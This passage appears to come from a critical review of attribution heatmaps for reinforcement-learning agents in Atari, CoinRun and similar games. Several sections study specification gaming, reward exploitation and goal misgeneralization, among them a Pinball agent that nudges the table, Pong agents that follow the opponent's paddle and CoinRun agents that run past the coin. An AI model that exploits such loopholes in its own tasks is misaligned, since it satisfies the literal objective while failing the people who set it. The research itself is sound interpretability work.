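The ball doubles its speed when it hits a brick above the two lowest rows. According to Lapuschkin and colleagues, the network recognises the faster ball and moves to a second phase, in which it aims at the leftmost column of bricks. Relevance is then on the ball and the part of the wall where the tunnel is forming. The ball can reach the third row only where the two rows below it are gone, so it speeds up at about the time the wall first has a deep gap. The network could be responding to either change, and the recording is not enough to confirm that speed is the trigger.

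Once the tunnel is open, the agent sends the ball through it to the space above the wall. A cloud of relevance then stays there, even while the ball is below the wall. The researchers regard this cloud as clear evidence of the agent's strategy. It may be weaker evidence, because open space above the wall predicts points whether or not the agent is steering the ball toward it. Only experiments that change the game can show whether the agent is aiming for that space.

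Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the Breakout tunnel as a very efficient strategy that human players also use. In its description of the game, the Farama Foundation likewise suggests breaking through to "let the ball wreak havoc on the other side". The tunnel is therefore a better example of an agent finding a known strategy with only the score to guide it than of play no person would think of.

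Lapuschkin and colleagues give two views of how much credit the agent deserves for digging a tunnel. One is that tunnelling shows advanced planning, because the agent must prepare for a reward many moves away. The other is that the only intelligence is in the design of the training, since reinforcement learning is built to favour delayed rewards. They found support for the second view in an odd failure late in the game.

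### The stall at step 764

Trained agents normally still make one random move in ten, but Lapuschkin and colleagues let one play Breakout with no random moves. At step 764, about 51 seconds into the game, it stopped playing and did not resume.

Ten steps earlier, relevance on the paddle peaked as the agent moved it right to meet the falling ball. A second, smaller peak came about four steps before the stall, as the ball missed the paddle and left the screen. After that, the paddle received hardly any relevance. The agent had to press the fire button to serve the next ball, but it never did. It kept choosing to move right, although the paddle was already against the edge and half hidden. Because the paddle couldn't move, the picture didn't change, and a network with fixed weights always produces the same output for the same picture.

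The problem almost disappears when random moves are switched on. If one move in ten is random and one random move in four is fire, the agent presses the button once in 40 decisions on average, or about every 2.7 seconds. Many programmers avoid the problem with code that serves the ball for the agent, which the Farama Foundation calls a "fire reset" wrapper. Such a wrapper would also have hidden this fault.

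Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the agent stalls because it had seen too few screens with almost no bricks left to learn to press fire there, as it had learned to do at the start of a game. They also note that it stalls only when the paddle is away from the centre. Both ideas would be easy to check by placing the paddle at various points under walls of various sizes and recording which action the network ranks highest.

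The arithmetic of Q-learning suggests why this mistake is so easy to make. A Q-value is calculated as if the agent will act in the best way from the next step on. Suppose pressing fire is worth 3.00. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving right is worth 2.97, because the agent wastes only one step and can then press fire. An error of just over 1 per cent in the network's estimate is enough to rank the wrong action first, and on a frozen screen the same error repeats forever. The Q-value gap would not reveal the problem. With correct Q-values, the gap on this frame is 0.01, about the same as when the ball is far from the paddle, although the agent's choice here decides whether the game continues.

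The heatmap adds little to this diagnosis, because anyone watching can see that the game has frozen and that the agent is pushing the paddle against the edge. The researchers say the network "loses track of the paddle", but low relevance on the paddle might be normal when no ball is in play, because the paddle's position then has little effect on the expected score. To distinguish between these explanations, they would need to compare this map with maps from times when the agent lost a ball and did restart play.

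### Video Pinball without the flippers

The Video Pinball agent plays above human level. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* uses a scale for these agents on which 0 per cent is random play and 100 per cent is a professional games tester's score. Atari describes the game as requiring skilful control of the flippers, but Lapuschkin and colleagues' agent controls the ball entirely by nudging the table.

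Its play goes through a regular sequence, and the relevance moves with it:

| Stage | What happens in the game | Where the relevance is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent nudges the ball toward a pipe at the top right | The ball and the right-hand pipe |
| 2 | The ball passes through the pipe four times, which earns an extra ball | The icons at the bottom that count the passes |
| 3 | The screen flashes, and the agent nudges the ball over to the left | The left-hand pipe, with none left on the icons |
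| 4 | The ball bounces through the left-hand pipe again and again | The ball and the left-hand pipe |

The flippers do not stand out on the map at any stage, and Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the agent ignores them completely. They judged this by eye from maps scaled to the strongest pixel in each frame, which makes small amounts of relevance invisible. They computed relevance figures for the Breakout paddle but give none for the flippers.

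The nudging is delicate, because too much of it would tilt the table. The agent stayed just under the limit.

The paper's main text and the *Description of Supplementary Files* that accompanies its videos get two details wrong. They say that the four passes activate a multiplier, but according to the appendix and Atari's rules, the passes earn an extra ball. They also say that the agent goes on to score "infinitely", but in the 95-second game that the researchers recorded, the ball bounced away from the left-hand pipe near the end, and the agent had to start again from the first stage.

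The researchers call the plan highly strategic. In their interpretation, the agent first secures an extra ball to prolong the game, then switches sides because each pass through the left-hand pipe also raises a bonus that the game awards when the ball is lost. The agent's training probably could not have rewarded planning that far ahead. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, a bonus that arrives after 30 seconds, or 450 decisions, counts for about 1 per cent of its value. If the training also clipped rewards, as the original Atari system did, a large bonus would be worth no more than a small one. The agent clearly switches sides after the fourth pass, and the flash or the icons could be its cue, but it may switch for a much more immediate reason than the bonus at the end of the ball.

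### Whether the agent is cheating

Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that nudging is cheating by human standards but, for the agent, just a clever way to score. The agent maximises long-term reward, as it was trained to do, and keeps to the rules of the game. However, it exploits weak points in the game and plays in a way that doesn't match our idea of how to play. People who play sport have unwritten agreements about fairness, and those who ignore them can be excluded. An agent faces no such consequences unless someone builds them into the game or the reward.

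They also object on practical grounds that the strategy would fail on a real pinball table, which tilts after a few strong shoves, or in an updated version of the video game that prevented so much nudging. Whether or not nudging is fair, a developer who wants an agent that can play pinball in general doesn't have one.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down instead. Krakovna and colleagues argue that when researchers use Atari games to compare training algorithms, it does not matter whether an agent exploits a loophole, and doing so is even a good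 sign. They see it as a problem when someone wants the intended outcome in the world. They add that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum from welcome to unwelcome, with no objective way to divide it.

By that definition, the charge against the Pinball agent is fairly weak. According to Atari, a player should try to prevent the ball from draining and build up the highest score they can, and the agent does both. Atari also lists nudging among the controls and sets the penalty for overusing it. Unlike the robot arm, which left its task undone, the Pinball agent completed its task with an unexpected choice of permitted controls. The charge against the Breakout agent is weaker still. The appendix discusses both the tunnel and the nudging as possible cheating, but the main text describes the tunnel as strategy and uses the word "loophole" only for the nudging.

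Whether a strategy counts as cheating depends on what the designers wanted and what other players accept. The network contains neither, so a heatmap could help someone notice the strategy but not judge whether it is cheating.

### Heatmaps against a log of the agent's actions

Lapuschkin and colleagues claim that heatmaps reveal an agent's strategy better than observation alone. They write that one game with heatmaps is enough to see that the Breakout agent's strategy is to build a tunnel or that the Pinball agent ignores the flippers, while an observer without heatmaps would have to watch many more games and might still miss this.

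They did not test this by comparing observers who had the maps with observers who saw only the game. Their only supporting evidence is that the source tags on the horse photographs went unnoticed for almost a decade. That is a poor comparison, because a photograph classifier produces only a label, while a game agent leaves a record of every move that observers can watch.

In Video Pinball, that record is enough to check how often the agent uses the flippers. Pushing the joystick left, right or up raises one or both flippers, while the same push with the red button held down nudges the table. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* lists these as separate actions, such as "left" and "left with fire". A few lines of code can count how many of the more than a thousand decisions in a minute and a half of play moved a flipper.

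A raw count of flipper commands could mislead slightly, since an agent may move the flippers when the ball is too far away for it to matter. Counting only the commands given when the ball is close would solve that. A better check is to replace every flipper command with "do nothing" and let the agent play on. If its average score over many games stays the same, it doesn't need the flippers.

The heatmap cannot replace this check, because it measures which parts of the input matter, and the claim is about the agent's actions. The flippers are always in the same place at the bottom of the table, so an agent could learn when to flip from the position of the ball alone. Its heatmap would then show no relevance on the flippers, even though it used them constantly. A heatmap could also show relevance on flippers that the agent never uses, if they stood out against the background or if the ball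 often drained between them.

The researchers first noticed that the heatmaps of a well-trained agent concentrated on a few high-scoring switches and left out the flippers. The heatmaps did not show how the agent moved the ball, so the researchers inspected the games in which this happened and found that it was nudging the table.

The map was more useful for the icons at the bottom of the screen. It showed relevance on them during the four passes but not afterwards, which suggests that the agent may have been using them to count its passes. A log of actions could not have suggested this, because none of the agent's actions touch the icons. However, the icons also change at exactly those moments and may attract relevance for that reason. One test would be to show the agent the wrong number of icons and see whether it leaves the right-hand pipe too early or too late.

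A simple log can also help detect the Breakout tunnel without a map. Recording the order in which the bricks disappear would show whether the leftmost column empties much faster than the others. If it does so game after game, the agent is digging at the side. The map might show this a little earlier in the game, before many bricks are gone, but nobody has measured how much earlier.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

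One person can study the maps from one game, but not the maps from thousands of games or photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which sorts maps into groups so that a person needs to look at only a few from each. It works in five steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every frame or photograph in the collection.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size by adding up the relevance in each square of a grid. For photographs, the researchers used a 20 by 20 grid and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
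3. Link each map to the few others most like it. The number of links is the logarithm of the number of maps, which is about 7 for a game with 931 of them.
4. Find out how many groups the links form.
5. If desired, draw all the maps as points on a flat chart, with similar maps close together. The researchers used a standard method called t-SNE for this.

The fourth step relies on a result from the mathematics of networks. Let W be a table with a 1 for every linked pair of maps and a 0 for every other pair, and let D be a table whose diagonal holds each map's number of links, with zeros everywhere else. The *graph Laplacian* is

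$$L = D - W$$

and the number of its eigenvalues that equal zero is the number of separate groups. (The eigenvalues of a table like this are a set of numbers, one per map, that describe how its links hold together.)

If four maps are linked in pairs, the first to the second and the third to the fourth, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, with one zero for each group. Real groups are seldom completely separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the second map to the third, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is now exactly zero, but the second is close to it. The large jump from the second to the third, called the *eigengap*, indicates that there are still two groups with a weak connection between them. The researchers used a rescaled version of the Laplacian to compare collections of different sizes.

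They applied SpRAy to one game of Breakout and one of Video Pinball, each about 95 seconds long. In Breakout, the maps fell into two or three groups. The largest covered the early game, up to about time point 300 of 931, when the wall was mostly intact. A smaller, clearly separate group covered play after time point 850, when the tunnel was open and the ball was above the wall.

Video Pinball had three main groups. One matched the first stage of play at the right-hand pipe, which took up about 30 per cent of the game. The other two came from the stage at the left-hand pipe, about half the game, and differed in whether the ball was high or low.

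For comparison, the researchers ran the same analysis on the game frames alone, without the relevance maps. The frames split into many small groups, mostly stretches in which the screen looked similar. The maps gave fewer, larger groups because they leave out slow changes elsewhere on the screen, such as the gradual loss of bricks.

Lapuschkin and colleagues acknowledge that in these games SpRAy only recovered phases they had already seen by watching the games with heatmaps. Two of the three Pinball groups also suggest that it sorts frames partly by where the ball is rather than by what the agent is trying to do. Most of the relevance is on the ball, so two maps look alike when the ball is in the same place. Grouping the frames by ball position alone might have given much the same result, but the researchers did not try it.

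The method has a better record with photographs. On the horse pictures, it distinguished between the Fisher vector classifier's use of the horse and rider, the hurdles and the source tag. It also found a small group of aeroplane pictures with most of their relevance along the top and bottom edges, a pattern the researchers had missed when they went through the neural network's maps by hand. The network had learned to associate plain bands along these edges with aeroplanes. It needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each picture by repeating its outermost pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced bands of plain blue sky.

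They confirmed this by changing the padding. Random noise in the bands lowered the aeroplane score more than any other padding they tried, and plain sky-blue bands raised it for pictures without an aeroplane.

This flaw is the best argument for using SpRAy on game agents too, because nobody had been looking for it. A search for unknown strategies would need maps from many games and many separately trained agents, because a single recording mainly shows its agent's usual strategy. Consecutive frames also look alike, so they tend to group together for that reason alone. Taking only a few widely spaced frames from each game would reduce the problem.

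## Agents that rely on cues a human player would not use

An agent can differ from a human player in two ways. It may play oddly, like the Video Pinball agent that nudges the table instead of using the flippers, and a log of its actions is enough to detect this. Or it may make the moves a good player would make but base them on the wrong part of the screen, much as Clever Hans gave correct answers by watching the questioner. Both its score and its moves then look normal until something in the game changes. An attribution map should be most useful in this second case, because it estimates which inputs influenced the agent's moves, while a log records only the moves themselves.

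If researchers already knew about the wrong cue when they made an attribution map, the map shows that the method can detect such a cue, but not that a developer who didn't know about it would have noticed it.

### Hint pixels at the top of the frame

In 2018, Greydanus and colleagues deliberately added a hint to game frames by encoding a strong "expert" agent's most probable action in a few pixels at the top of each frame, with one pixel lit for that action. They then trained new agents by imitation, not from reward, to predict the expert's action. These agents could do well by reading the hint and ignoring the game. The researchers trained control agents in the same way, but gave the hint pixels random values.

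The researchers stopped training after 3 million frames, when every agent scored at or above the human level. They could not tell the two groups of agents apart by watching them play, but the groups' perturbation maps differed clearly in all three games tested.

This is better evidence than most heatmap comparisons because the control agents also had hint pixels on the screen, so the difference between the groups cannot come from the pixels being conspicuous. The test was easy, though, because the researchers knew where to look and the hints were at the edge of the picture, away from anything that matters in the game.

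Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of a hint-reading agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without maps and then with them. After each set, they asked which agent had the more robust strategy. After the plain videos, 11 students chose the control agent and 15 chose the hint-reading one. After the videos with maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8, about a quarter of the students, still chose the hint-reading one. Five could not tell each time. The maps probably helped, but no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing may account for some of the change.

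### Cues that researchers inferred from a map

The same study includes agents with no planted cue, in which the maps revealed something the researchers did not already know. One agent beat Pong's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached the agent, the map marked the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked against this one predictable opponent.

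They did not test this by changing the opponent, and their method of making the maps allows another explanation. The agent's network had a memory that carried information from frame to frame, but they blurred only the latest frame. If the memory already held the ball's path, blurring the ball once would have little effect, and the map would leave out the ball even though the agent depended on it.

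The researchers also made maps of agents that never reached human level. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents relied on the corridors, which look different once the character has eaten their dots, but not on the character or the ghosts. They suggested that these agents used the corridors to work out where the character was. This led the researchers to examine the rewards, and they found that agents received zero reward when a ghost caught them, so they were not directly penalised. In Enduro, a driving game, the map marked distant mountains instead of a car the agent needed to avoid.

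Low scores had already shown that these agents had a problem. The maps usefully suggested what it might be, but these suggestions also went untested.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

In the best-documented Atari case, researchers found the cue in a decision tree. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents whose decisions a person can read. The method has four steps:

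1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their positions and other properties.
2. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement to choose actions from these numbers.
4. An algorithm converts the network into a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers.

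The researchers read the tree of a Pong agent and found that it based its move on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames played by a random agent, sampled every ten frames, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996. The paddle may be the more reliable guide because the ball flickers on the screen.

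They then tested ordinary agents with the standard Atari network. In the normal game, the PPO agents averaged 16.4 points, above the human reference score of 14.6. When the opponent was invisible but still in play, their scores fell to about the level of random play. DQN agents failed in a similar way.

The maps had not revealed this. They marked the ball and both paddles, the objects one would expect a competent player to use. The maps were correct in that the opponent's paddle did matter to the agent, but they could not show that the agent was using it as a substitute for the ball.

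Hiding the opponent also produces images unlike any in training, and an agent could fail for that reason alone. Delfosse and colleagues therefore used a second version in which the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, and the agents failed there too. This situation is still new to the agents, but they saw every object on the screen during training.

The readable agents were easy to repair. The researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, and the agents trained without it averaged 17.5 points in the normal game and could also play against an invisible opponent.

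### Scores on simplified games

After the Pong result, it was unclear how many other Atari agents depend on something similar. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on variants of 17 games. Their software, HackAtari, overwrites values in the console's memory while a game runs. For example, it can freeze the opponent's paddle whenever the ball moves toward the agent. They mostly chose changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged, because failure on a harder game would not show that the agent had learned the wrong thing.

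The agents had trained only on the original games, for 200 million frames each, or about 39 days of play at 60 frames a second. The table gives scores for DQN, PPO and IMPALA, first on the original game and then on the variant. IMPALA is an actor-critic method that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. Here it used a more complex network. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results.

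| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing: the agent's boxer turns red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Space Invaders: shields move 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay still | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
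| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

In Pong, DQN went from winning about 21–2 to losing about 21–6. IMPALA lost only three points, although it was a weaker player to begin with. Pong agents therefore often depend on the opponent's paddle, but not inevitably.

To check that the variants were no harder, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online and assigned each one a game. Participants practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a variant for 15 minutes each. Average scores were higher on the variant in 13 of the 15 games tested. They were slightly lower in Bank Heist, where the variant adds police cars that chase the player, and more clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone played the variant last, so some of the improvement may come from practice.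 Even so, the results make it hard to argue that most of these variants are more difficult.

A lower score shows that the agent depended on something the change removed, but this need not be a visual cue. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys, which earns more points. Removing the monkeys removes these agents' main source of points. The collapse in their scores may therefore come from their unusual strategy, which an observer could have seen in the normal game, rather than from reliance on the wrong part of the picture.

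The Breakout result is easier to interpret because changing the colour of the ball and paddle does not change the rules or the best moves. However, colour changes did not always lower scores. DQN's score rose from 123 to 144 when all the bricks turned red, whereas the DQN agents of Beylier and colleagues had failed badly with recoloured bricks. The two groups trained their agents differently and may have used different colours, so the results do not show that DQN always depends on how the bricks look.

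Blüml and colleagues did not use maps to find these weaknesses. They argue that maps can show which regions of the screen matter but not the reasoning behind a choice, and that altering the game is the only way to expose the shortcuts of a network that nobody can interpret. Someone still has to think of the right alteration, and in Pong the idea came from the decision tree.

### A second ball that earns nothing

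Beylier and colleagues compared their maps with behaviour more directly. In the version of their custom Pong where only the first ball counts, the trained agents relied mainly on that ball, but the second ball still received some relevance until the end of training.

The group then tested 20 trained agents from each version of the game in 100 controlled trials, in which an agent could play either ball but not both. The agents most often played the ball that had received more relevance in their attention profiles. Those trained with the worthless second ball still played it sometimes.

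The researchers had added the second ball as a distraction, so they knew about it before they made the map. The map measured how much the agents still relied on that ball, and the trials supported the measurement. Counting how often an agent returned the second ball in normal play would probably have revealed the same habit, since relying on the ball affects the agent's visible moves.

Beylier and colleagues describe the behaviour as an unintended strategy, but the agents may partly be confusing the two balls. The balls look almost identical to the agents, so to identify the one that counts, an agent may have to compare how both move or check which one the opponent's paddle stays level with. It would then need some information about the second ball even if hitting that ball were not part of its strategy, and it would sometimes pick the wrong one. Training new agents with a much darker second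 ball would help to separate these explanations. If the new agents did not play the second ball, confusion was probably the cause of the original behaviour.

The rewards also give the agent little reason to stop. Returning the second ball costs nothing unless it makes the agent miss the first.

### Pressing buttons without looking at them

In the experiment with the simulated arm and four coloured buttons, Beylier and colleagues noticed that the agents relied more on proprioception (body sense) than on vision. They suspected that the agents had overfitted to the layout. The buttons never moved, so an agent could read the colour from the display and reach for a learned position without using the image of the button.

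People do much the same with light switches and keyboards, so this reliance isn't strange in itself. But unlike the agent, a person would look for the buttons if they moved.

To test their suspicion, the group trained ten agents with fixed buttons and ten with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres. After 50 million steps, the agents with moving buttons had significantly more relevance on the buttons in the image (p = 0.009). The difference was 1.31 standard deviations, which is large, and gradient maps showed the same increase. (The paper calls the test a paired t-test, but the p-value matches an ordinary comparison of two independent groups of ten, which suits this design better.)

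The comparison has a serious weakness because the two groups differed in skill as well as in what they had trained on. The agents with fixed buttons scored 76.4 on average, while those with moving buttons scored −4.5 and had hardly learned the task. An agent that has not learned to press buttons may put relevance on them because they are large and colourful, or because it is still at a stage of learning that the other group had passed.

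Here the group saw the map before becoming suspicious, but the follow-up experiment only weakly supports their suspicion. A simpler test would be to move the buttons for the ten skilled agents. If they pressed where the buttons used to be, they were relying on learned positions. To remove the difference in skill, the group could also compare the agents trained with moving buttons to equally low-scoring early checkpoints of the other agents.

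### CoinRun agents that run past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduces CoinRun, a game in which the character starts at the far left of a level and a coin, the only source of reward, lies at the far right. Hitting any of the obstacles between them ends the level. An agent that looks for the coin will therefore score about the same as one that just runs to the right.

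In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on levels where the coin was always at the end, then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. A second group repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and got the same result.

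The success rate can hide this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), another follow-up, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, collected it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could easily come from the trained agent being better at staying alive, so it is weak evidence that the agent was partly aiming for the coin.

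Researchers had used attribution to study a CoinRun agent before anyone reported the problem. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the agent's value estimate back to a hidden layer instead of to the pixels. They reduced that layer's activity to a few features and found that these detected various objects in the game. Their display showed which parts of the picture counted toward predicted success and which toward predicted failure.

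An attribution map can show that an agent detects objects and that they affect its value estimate. It is less useful for distinguishing the effects of two objects that always appear together. In a normal level the coin lies next to the end wall, so relevance in that corner could come from an agent that seeks the coin or from one that seeks the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues made gradient maps of the value estimate when they analyzed the failure. The maps marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. This is consistent with the agents' behavior, but it only illustrates a problem the researchers had already produced by moving the coin.

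Comparing images directly was more informative. The researchers computed the value estimate for 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with the coin visible and some without. The estimate was much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A developer could run this test without a heatmap, before the agent encounters a level where the coin has been moved.

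Even a correct map of the value estimate would have misled readers about the agent's behaviour. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent that acted on it should have stopped there. Instead, the agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The part of the network that estimates value had learned to assign high value to the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to keep moving right. A map of the policy might not have made this clear either, because "move right" is not an object with pixels to highlight.

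Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, so it had learned to look for the colour more than the shape. An attribution map made during training would have marked the yellow line whether the agent was relying on colour or shape.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. A maze game needed more variation. The agent had learned to run to the top right corner, where the cheese always lay, and it kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

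## Comparing the agent's heatmap with where human players look

When researchers say that an agent relies on something a person would ignore, they are usually guessing what a person would use. Eye-tracking recordings replace part of that guess with data. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares agents' attribution maps with human gaze maps in six Atari games to find out whether agents come to rely on the parts of the screen that skilled players look at, and whether differences between the maps explain the agents' mistakes.

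### The eye-tracking recordings

The gaze data come from *Atari-HEAD*, a public collection by Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019). Four amateur players played 20 games they already knew, for 117 hours in total, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze a thousand times a second. The average error in gaze position was less than 1 per cent of the screen's width.

Zhang and colleagues made the game wait at every frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down ran the game at 20 frames a second, instead of the console's normal 60. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react, so at normal speed each action would be recorded next to the wrong frame. In one Breakout example, the player moved the paddle 17 frames too late and lost the ball.

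This gave players time to look around. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes, one simple frame took a player 217 milliseconds and a single glance, while a complicated one took 1,158 milliseconds and several eye movements. The extra time also raised their scores. They averaged 440 points at Breakout in 15 minutes, compared with about 30 for people who played at full speed in earlier studies.

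Players seldom used the pause, however. Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Eyes*, found that in three of the games each frame usually stayed on the screen for 50 milliseconds, as in continuous play. The recordings therefore mostly show people playing at a third of normal speed, with occasional stops to think.

### Predicting gaze on frames no person has seen

Guo and colleagues wanted to compare maps on frames from the agents' own games, but nobody had recorded human gaze on those frames. They differ from the frames in expert play because agents get into trouble that experts avoid and seldom reach the late stages of a game. The researchers therefore trained a network for each game to predict where a person would look.

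The network takes the four latest frames as input. Three convolutional layers shrink them, and three more layers expand the result into a gaze map of 84 by 84 pixels whose values add up to 1. The training target is the recorded gaze, with each position blurred to cover the pixels around it. The researchers tested the network on whole playing sessions left out of training, so that it could not score well by memorising nearly identical neighbouring frames.

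The predicted maps had an average correlation of 0.562 with the recorded gaze. That is high for this kind of task, and some of the shortfall is unavoidable because a player looks at one spot at a time, while the model has to spread its prediction over all the spots a player might choose. But the figure applies to frames from human games, and the model may be less accurate in the unfamiliar situations that agents get into.

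Accuracy ranged from 0.447 to 0.666 across games. Guo and colleagues list Ms. Pac-Man as the easiest game to predict and Montezuma's Revenge as the hardest, but Zhang and colleagues had earlier found nearly the reverse with almost the same network. Two columns in Guo and colleagues' table are probably swapped.

### Two measures of similarity

Guo and colleagues made the agents' maps by applying the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues to PPO agents. They trained five agents for each setting and averaged their maps, which were very similar (average correlation 0.924). They tested on 100 frames from each game, taken from a trained agent's play.

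They scaled each agent map P to add up to 1, like the gaze map Q, and compared the two in two ways. The first is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is the covariance of the two maps divided by the product of their standard deviations:

$$CC(P,Q) = \frac{\sigma(P,Q)}{\sigma_P\,\sigma_Q}$$

The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is lower when the maps are more alike. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

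$$KL(P,Q) = \sum_{i,j} Q_{ij}\,\log\!\left(\epsilon + \frac{Q_{ij}}{\epsilon + P_{ij}}\right)$$

In an invented example, two agents each play Breakout on a screen with only four cells. Agent A relies on the wall as well as the ball and paddle, while agent B relies almost entirely on the ball.

| Cell | Human gaze | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Paddle | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
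| Wall | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Score display | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Correlation with gaze** | | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| **KL divergence from gaze** | | 0.35 | 1.57 |

The correlation for agent A is calculated from each cell's difference from the average of 0.25. These differences are 0.24, 0.24, −0.24, −0.24 in the human column and 0.08, 0.08, 0.08, −0.24 in the agent's. The products of matching differences add up to 0.0768. Dividing this by √(0.2304 × 0.0768), where the two numbers are the columns' sums of squared differences, gives 0.58. Agent B gets the same result because an extra object and a missing one lower the correlation by the same amount.

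The divergence separates the two agents because it multiplies each cell's term by Q, the human share. A cell that people ignore therefore has little direct effect on the total, whatever the agent does with it. The wall's term changes agent A's total by only −0.03. The paddle's term adds 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01), or 1.91, to agent B's total, because people look at the paddle and the agent neglects it. Agent A's attention to the wall still raises its total, but only because the shares must add up to 1 and less is left for the ball and paddle.

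Guo and colleagues wanted a measure like this because something a player isn't looking at may still matter.

### How similarity changed during training

The average correlation between the agents' maps and the human gaze maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 by the end. Beylier and colleagues describe this as a gradual convergence toward human gaze. The maps did become more similar, but 0.320 is far from convergence, especially compared with the correlation of 0.924 between the maps of separately trained agents.

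Similarity also tracked the score. Over ten checkpoints, the two had an average correlation of 0.813 in the five games where the agents scored. (They never scored in Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores dangerous underground rooms and points are rare.)

As controls, the researchers compared the agents' maps with two maps that involve no gaze data. One marks whatever moved between two frames. The other comes from a classic model of what catches the eye, based on contrasts in colour, brightness and the direction of edges. The trained agents' maps resembled human gaze more than either control. This table gives the correlation between the score and the agents' similarity to each kind of map:

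| Game | Human gaze | Motion | Eye-catching features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.66 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.08 |
| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.69 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.59 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | −0.65 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.26 |

In Breakout, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, the similarity of the agent's heatmap to plain motion tracked the score almost as well as its similarity to human gaze. An agent that was only learning to respond to moving objects would produce much the same curve. The evidence for a similarity specific to human gaze is clearest in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and has to surface for oxygen.

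Guo and colleagues write that small changes in similarity reliably predict changes in performance. Ten points on two rising curves cannot establish that, because almost anything that increases during training will correlate with the score. A stricter test would be to check whether the score rises more than usual between checkpoints where similarity also does.

To check that the gaze model had not distorted the results, the researchers repeated the analysis on frames from human games, using the points where players had actually looked. The divergence measure was still significantly related to the score in four of the five games, all but Frostbite.

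They also compared finished agents trained with six other algorithms, including DQN, A2C and two evolutionary ones. Among 24 agents per game, those with more human-like maps tended to score higher. The correlation averaged 0.631 across games, ranging from 0.298 in Frostbite (not significant) to 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man. This is better evidence than the training curves because it doesn't involve a shared upward trend. Still, each algorithm supplied three to five of the 24 agents, so they are not independent, and the better algorithms may differ in many other ways.

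### The centre of the screen

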